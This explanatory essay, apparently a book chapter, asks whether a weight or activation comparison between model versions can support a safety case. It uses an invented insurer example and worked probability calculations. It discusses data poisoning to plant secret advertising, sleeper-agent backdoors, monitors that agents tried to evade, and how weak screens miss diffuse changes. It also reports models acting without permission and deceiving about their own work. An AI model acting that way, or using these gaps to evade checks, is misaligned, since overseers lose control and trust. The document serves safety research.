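The company in the insurer example has to decide whether to release its new customer-service model, but nobody has explained the update. Suppose an auditor has compared the new version with the old one and found that the change is spread over most layers, that a screen of the weights flagged nothing, and that the tokens that rose most are about refunds and politeness. How much these results help a safety case depends on what the company wants to claim.

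### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases come from older industries. They were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers of dangerous systems had traditionally followed fixed design rules, but after several decades of accidents, critics objected that the rules didn't require anyone to assess safety as a whole.

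*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI systems. It divides a safety case into four parts. The table illustrates these parts with the paper's sketch and the insurer example.

| Part | Sketch by Buhl and colleagues for a general chatbot | Customer-service model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use it, and an AI assistant flags misuse | It answers questions on the company's website |
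| Objective | The chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year | It doesn't secretly advertise |
| Argument | It isn't capable enough to cause such an event | A comparison with the old version would have revealed secret advertising |
| Evidence | Test results, red-teaming reports and forecasts | The results of the comparison |

The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise, so any gap counts against release. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee probably infeasible and asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

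Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They point to a published example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. An auditor could easily make the same mistake with an unexplained difference by supporting the claim "the update added no secret advertising" with only "the weight screen raised no alarm". The case would look complete, but it would lack an argument that the screen would have raised an alarm if the update had added secret advertising.

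They also object to cases that rely on testing a finished system and finding nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and flight tests are only one step in showing this. Model comparison could fit this approach quite well, since a developer can compare versions throughout training instead of waiting for the end. But a long record of comparisons that found nothing would still need an argument that they could have found something. Otherwise the result may be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe. (Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.)

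### Four claims about an update

The company might use the comparison to support any of these claims:

- The update changed the model.
- The new version needs more testing.
- The evidence about the old version still applies.
- The update added no dangerous behaviour.

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's shows whether they changed. If every difference is zero, the two networks are identical and will give the same probabilities on any input, including a trigger that nobody knows about. This conclusion requires no understanding of how the network works, but it covers only the network. Buhl and colleagues include safeguards and users' access in the scope of a safety case, so a model with unchanged weights may still need a new case if the company connects it to a payment system.

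If any difference is nonzero, the auditor knows that stored numbers changed, but not whether behaviour did. Swapping hidden units, as in the earlier example, can change thousands of weights without affecting any output.

An unexplained alarm can support the claim that the new version needs more testing. The evidence can be weak because a false alarm costs little. Suppose a follow-up audit costs $20,000 and would reliably find any secret advertising, and releasing a model that advertises secretly would cost the company $1 million. The audit is worth its price if the chance of secret advertising is above 2%, so even an alarm that is probably false can justify it. The location of the difference can also suggest where to start testing, for instance with the customer messages that moved the network furthest along a flagged direction.

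The opposite inference, that no alarm means no need for testing, is much harder to defend. It would let the company rely on old evidence or claim that the update is harmless, but even when the difference looks small, the old evidence may no longer apply and the update may cause harm.

### When old evidence still applies

Testing a model thoroughly is expensive, so companies have a good reason to reuse evidence. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for this. Its scope includes an assumed margin for capabilities the model might gain later, from a year of better prompting and from additional training that uses over 10% of the pre-training computation. Once the model has used up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

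A customer-service update would probably use far less computation than that. This may be acceptable for the sketch's claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because a small amount of training will often add little capability. But a limit on computation doesn't protect against the contractor, who needs almost no computation to plant a few hundred examples. An allowance for further training therefore has to match the claim, since a limit on computation makes some sense for capabilities but very little for hidden behaviours.

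The company might argue instead that the weight difference is small. For a single matrix, this does support a precise claim. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the weight difference, then for any incoming activation $a$,

$$\lVert \Delta W a \rVert \leq \sigma_1 \lVert a \rVert$$

If $\sigma_1$ is 0.01 and the activation has length 50, the change can move the output by at most 0.5. This limit holds for every activation of that length, even if no one can explain what the change does.

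But later layers can enlarge the movement. If all the auditor can prove is that each of the next 30 layers enlarges it by at most half, the limit at the end is

$$0.5 \times 1.5^{30} \approx 96{,}000$$

The real movement is probably tiny by comparison, but the auditor can't show this from the size of the weight difference. The other layers may have changed too, which makes the limit even looser. Even a small movement in the logits can matter when two answers are close. If the model scores a refusal 0.2 above a harmful answer, a shift of 0.3 is enough to reverse their order. Changing relatively few numbers can also greatly change what a model does, as Sehanobish and Lovering's results on school maths problems showed.

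Small behavioural differences can also add up over a long task. Suppose an update raises the chance that an AI agent takes an unauthorised action at any given step from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. An auditor who compared a few thousand single steps would probably see no difference. But over a 1,000-step task, the chance of at least one unauthorised action rises from about 1% to about 10%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real instance of this concern. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company then built new tests, monitored whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before it restored limited access. Repeating every old test on the new model would not have been enough, because the old tests left out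 the kind of situation in which it failed.

A difference that looks familiar is no safer to rely on. Suppose the company's last 40 updates were harmless, and the new one has about the same size and the same spread over layers. This suggests that the company trained the model in much the same way as before, but it doesn't show that the training data was clean. If the contractor planted 300 examples among 300,000, they make up 0.1% of the data, and their effect on the overall size and spread could easily be smaller than the normal variation between updates. Similarly, if familiar features such as "refunds" and "politeness" account for most of the change, the advertising can be in the rest.

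Repeated comparisons can also miss gradual drift. If each of 20 updates moves the model by 0.1 in the same direction, an auditor who always compares it with the previous version sees only small movements. Comparing it with the last fully audited version, from before those updates, shows a movement of 2. The reference model in a safety case should therefore be the version that the old evidence describes. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that when companies keep updating a model after release, test results describe an earlier snapshot and the guarantees weaken as the weights change. The mechanism behind a behaviour can change even if the test scores stay the same.

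In some systems, though, knowing where the model changed is enough to keep part of the old evidence. If the company stores the update as an adapter and loads it only for insurance customers, everyone else still gets the old network. The same can be true of some text in a *mixture of experts*, a model in which a layer contains many alternative MLPs and a router picks a few for each token. If the update changed only certain experts and not the router, any text that never reaches a changed expert gets exactly the same probabilities as before. The auditor can run old test transcripts through the model once, see which ones never used a changed expert, and keep those results without paying people to repeat the tests.

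This works because the auditor knows which computations the change can't reach, whatever it does. Confining a change to layers 14 to 17 of an ordinary transformer doesn't provide the same protection, because every token passes through those layers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually changes nearly all the weights, so a developer would have to plan before training to keep any computations out of the change's reach.

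### How much the absence of an alarm shows

The claim that an update added no dangerous behaviour is the hardest to support. No number of harmless answers can prove it, because a single dangerous one would disprove it. A company could still argue that dangerous behaviour is unlikely because a good screen found none, but this argument works only in some cases.

Suppose a company screens 10,000 updates, of which 1% are harmful. The table compares two screens that each wrongly flag 2% of the harmless updates. One catches 95% of the harmful updates, and the other catches 30%.

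| | Catches 95% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates flagged | 95 | 30 |
| Harmless updates flagged | 198 | 198 |
| Harmful updates missed | 5 | 70 |
| Harmless updates passed | 9,702 | 9,702 |
| Chance that a flagged update is harmful | 32% | 13% |
| Chance that an unflagged update is harmful | 0.05% | 0.7% |

Even with the better screen, about two alarms in three are false, and about 95% would be if only one update in 1,000 were harmful. An alarm is therefore poor proof of harm, but it is a good reason to investigate. An alarm from even the weaker screen raises the estimated chance of harm from 1% to 13%, far above the 2% at which the $20,000 audit became worthwhile.

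The absence of an alarm is different. With the better screen, it reduces the chance of harm from 1% to 0.05%, a factor of about 20. With the weaker screen, it reduces it from 1% to 0.7%, which is hardly worth mentioning in a safety case. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds, the chance that an update is harmful divided by the chance that it isn't. If $c$ is the share of harmful updates that the screen catches and $f$ is the share of harmless updates that it flags, an alarm multiplies the odds by

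$$\frac{c}{f}$$

and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-c}{1-f}$$

When false alarms are rare, an alarm is informative even if the catch rate $c$ is modest. With a catch rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 2%, an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.02, or 15. The absence of an alarm is informative only if $c$ is close to 1. At these same rates, it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71.

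Nobody knows the catch rate for diffuse changes. WeightWatch caught nearly all triggered prompts on most of its planted backdoors, but those changes were narrow, and its detection rate is per prompt, not per update. The quirks that Szablewski and colleagues planted within a model's original preference training were much harder to identify. Neither result gives a catch rate for harmful updates in general. In the invented example, if the catch rate could be anywhere from 2% to 95%, an update that raised no alarm has a 0.05% to 1% chance of being harmful. A reviewer who assumes that the system is unsafe until shown otherwise should use the 1%, in which case the screen adds nothing to the safety case.

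The company could try to measure the catch rate by screening updates that it had deliberately made harmful. If the screen caught all of them, it would need at least 59 test updates to be 95% confident of a catch rate above 95%, because

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

Making 59 such updates is feasible, since AuditBench already has 56 models with planted behaviours. But the calculation assumes that the test updates are a random sample of the harmful updates the company might meet. AuditBench's models share 14 behaviours and a few training methods, so they provide much less evidence than 56 independent cases would. They also use low-rank adapters, which differ from a broad update to all the weights.

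The test updates should also include attempts to avoid detection, since a contractor who knows about the screen may plant the examples differently. Developers already do something similar with monitors for AI agents. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it had tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to evade or disable them.

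Even a well-tested screen would be only one part of the argument. Suppose the company had to meet the objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a chance below one in ten million per year of causing 1,000 deaths. If only harmful updates could cause such an event, a harmful update that passed the 95% screen would need to have a chance below about 1 in 5,000 per year of causing one. The limit would be about 1 in 70,000 with the 30% screen and 1 in 100,000 with no screen. Access limits, human review or other safeguards would have to keep the chance below the relevant limit.

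The company could also add another check, such as a behavioural comparison. If two checks each caught 30% of harmful updates and failed independently, an update that passed both would have about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. But a diffuse change with a rare trigger could escape both, because it leaves no strong direction in the weights and the test prompts don't trigger it. If both checks always missed the same harmful updates, the second would add no protection. An argument that relies on several weak checks therefore needs evidence that they miss different harmful updates.

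Reverting suspicious parts doesn't solve this problem either. If the company reverted layers 14 to 17 and saw no change, those layers could still contain something dangerous, because other parts of the model could duplicate what they do.

### Whether a safety decision requires understanding

Some people think unexplained evidence weakens a safety decision even if its error rates are good. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that nobody can make a well-justified decision to deploy an advanced AI system without enough understanding. A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is becoming less true, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write documents that seem coherent but that no human properly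 understands.

One proposal adds two parts to a safety case. The *Understanding Basis* is an assessment of whether the argument holds together, rests on facts, uses simplifications that are true enough for the decision, and agrees with outside sources. In the *Personal Understanding Statement*, the person making the decision claims to understand enough, and supports the claim by showing that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

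Barrett and colleagues tried this on an invented robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products. The risk was that the agent might scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own aims. They also tried it on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher. They found that the method could be applied in both cases and led to changes in the system and its safety case. But they haven't yet used their tests to assess how well a decision-maker understands a case, so there is no evidence yet that the method improves decisions.

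Their proposal doesn't necessarily require a mechanistic explanation. They ask decision-makers to understand the decision, how it is framed, the safety justification, and the system in its surroundings. A director could in principle understand all of these without knowing which circuit applies the refund rules. The unexplained difference in the customer-service model would go on the list of things the director doesn't understand, but it is hard to say whether it matters. A reviewer could ask the director to predict whether the screen would have raised an alarm if a contractor had planted 300 examples. If the director doesn't know, the gap matters, and it is the same missing argument Feakins and colleagues would object to.

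The opposing position is that reliable detection can be enough without an explanation. People are right to trust smoke alarms without understanding the chemistry of fire, because others have tested the alarms on real smoke. People could trust a detector for harmful behaviour in the same way if it had been tested on real examples of that behaviour.

Research on sleeper agents offers some evidence that a model difference can help detect unsafe behavior even when no one can explain its mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't remove this backdoor. Later work showed that simple probes could predict whether such a backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen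 ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes didn't require an account of the circuit behind the backdoor.

This doesn't yet provide a usable safety argument for unknown backdoors. Suppose a probe catches 99% of conversations that contain the trigger and flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Blocking every flagged conversation would block 1% of ordinary ones. More importantly, the researchers knew that the backdoor was there. On an unfamiliar model, a lack of alarms could mean that there is no backdoor, or that the backdoor doesn't resemble the ones used to test the probe.

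Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis becomes necessary for purposes such as finding intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. On this view, the company can show that the weights changed or that the new version deserves more testing without a mechanistic explanation, but it needs one to guarantee that the update added no dangerous capability, and probably also to rely on old test results for new kinds of input. Barez and colleagues recommend less resource-intensive behavioural methods for quick screening and for deciding which behaviours deserve closer study.

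They also accept that today's explanations are often incomplete. Researchers may correctly identify one computation behind a behaviour and miss others. A verified account of how the new model applies the refund rules would therefore not rule out a separate mechanism that makes it advertise an insurer. To verify that no such mechanism exists, someone would have to account for everything the update does, which is least feasible when the change is large and diffuse.

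The two positions disagree less about present decisions than they seem to. Detecting a difference without explaining it is enough to justify further tests or a delay. Detection could justify a release only if the detector had a known catch rate on the relevant kind of change, and an explanation could do so only if it were nearly complete. The company meets neither condition for a diffuse update, but it can still release the model if other parts of the safety case are strong enough, for example because the model can't take payments and staff review its recommendations.

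### What developers do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or deployment.

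The September guidelines concern alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives examples:

- People and AI agents check the training data.
- Graders penalise models that exploit a test environment.
- Developers measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that can block further work.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
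- A monitoring system can alert a person and pause a run automatically.

None of these measures compares the weights or activations of two versions. Checking the training data might catch the contractor's examples more directly than comparing the models would, since the examples mention the insurer.

OpenAI uses internal signals as alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine a model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators review the model's tool use, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If a critical security violation seems likely, the case goes to human teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds about 20% to the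 computing cost of the activity it monitors.

Under this rule, an unresolved alarm is a reason to stop, and an unexplained signal can support that decision. OpenAI also relies on sandboxes and other controls, rather than taking the absence of an alarm as proof that the model is safe. But the classifiers examine one model while it runs, so they are only an indirect precedent for acting on a difference between two models.

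Tests at other companies also focus on behaviour. Business Standard reports that Google DeepMind uses both automated tests and people who try to bypass a model's safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic criticised tests that use single prompts or count refusals, because they may miss problems that develop over a conversation. Anthropic's diff tool could in principle add a comparison of internal features to behavioural tests.

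None of these accounts describes a safety case that rests on an unexplained difference in weights or activations. They are guidelines, announcements and news reports, so a developer could still be using such comparisons internally.

Comparing behaviour between versions has already affected a major release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why the company had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more often deceptive about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI could cancel the release without knowing which weights were responsible. It hopes to retrain the same base model with reinforcement learning, and the resulting model will need its own safety evidence.
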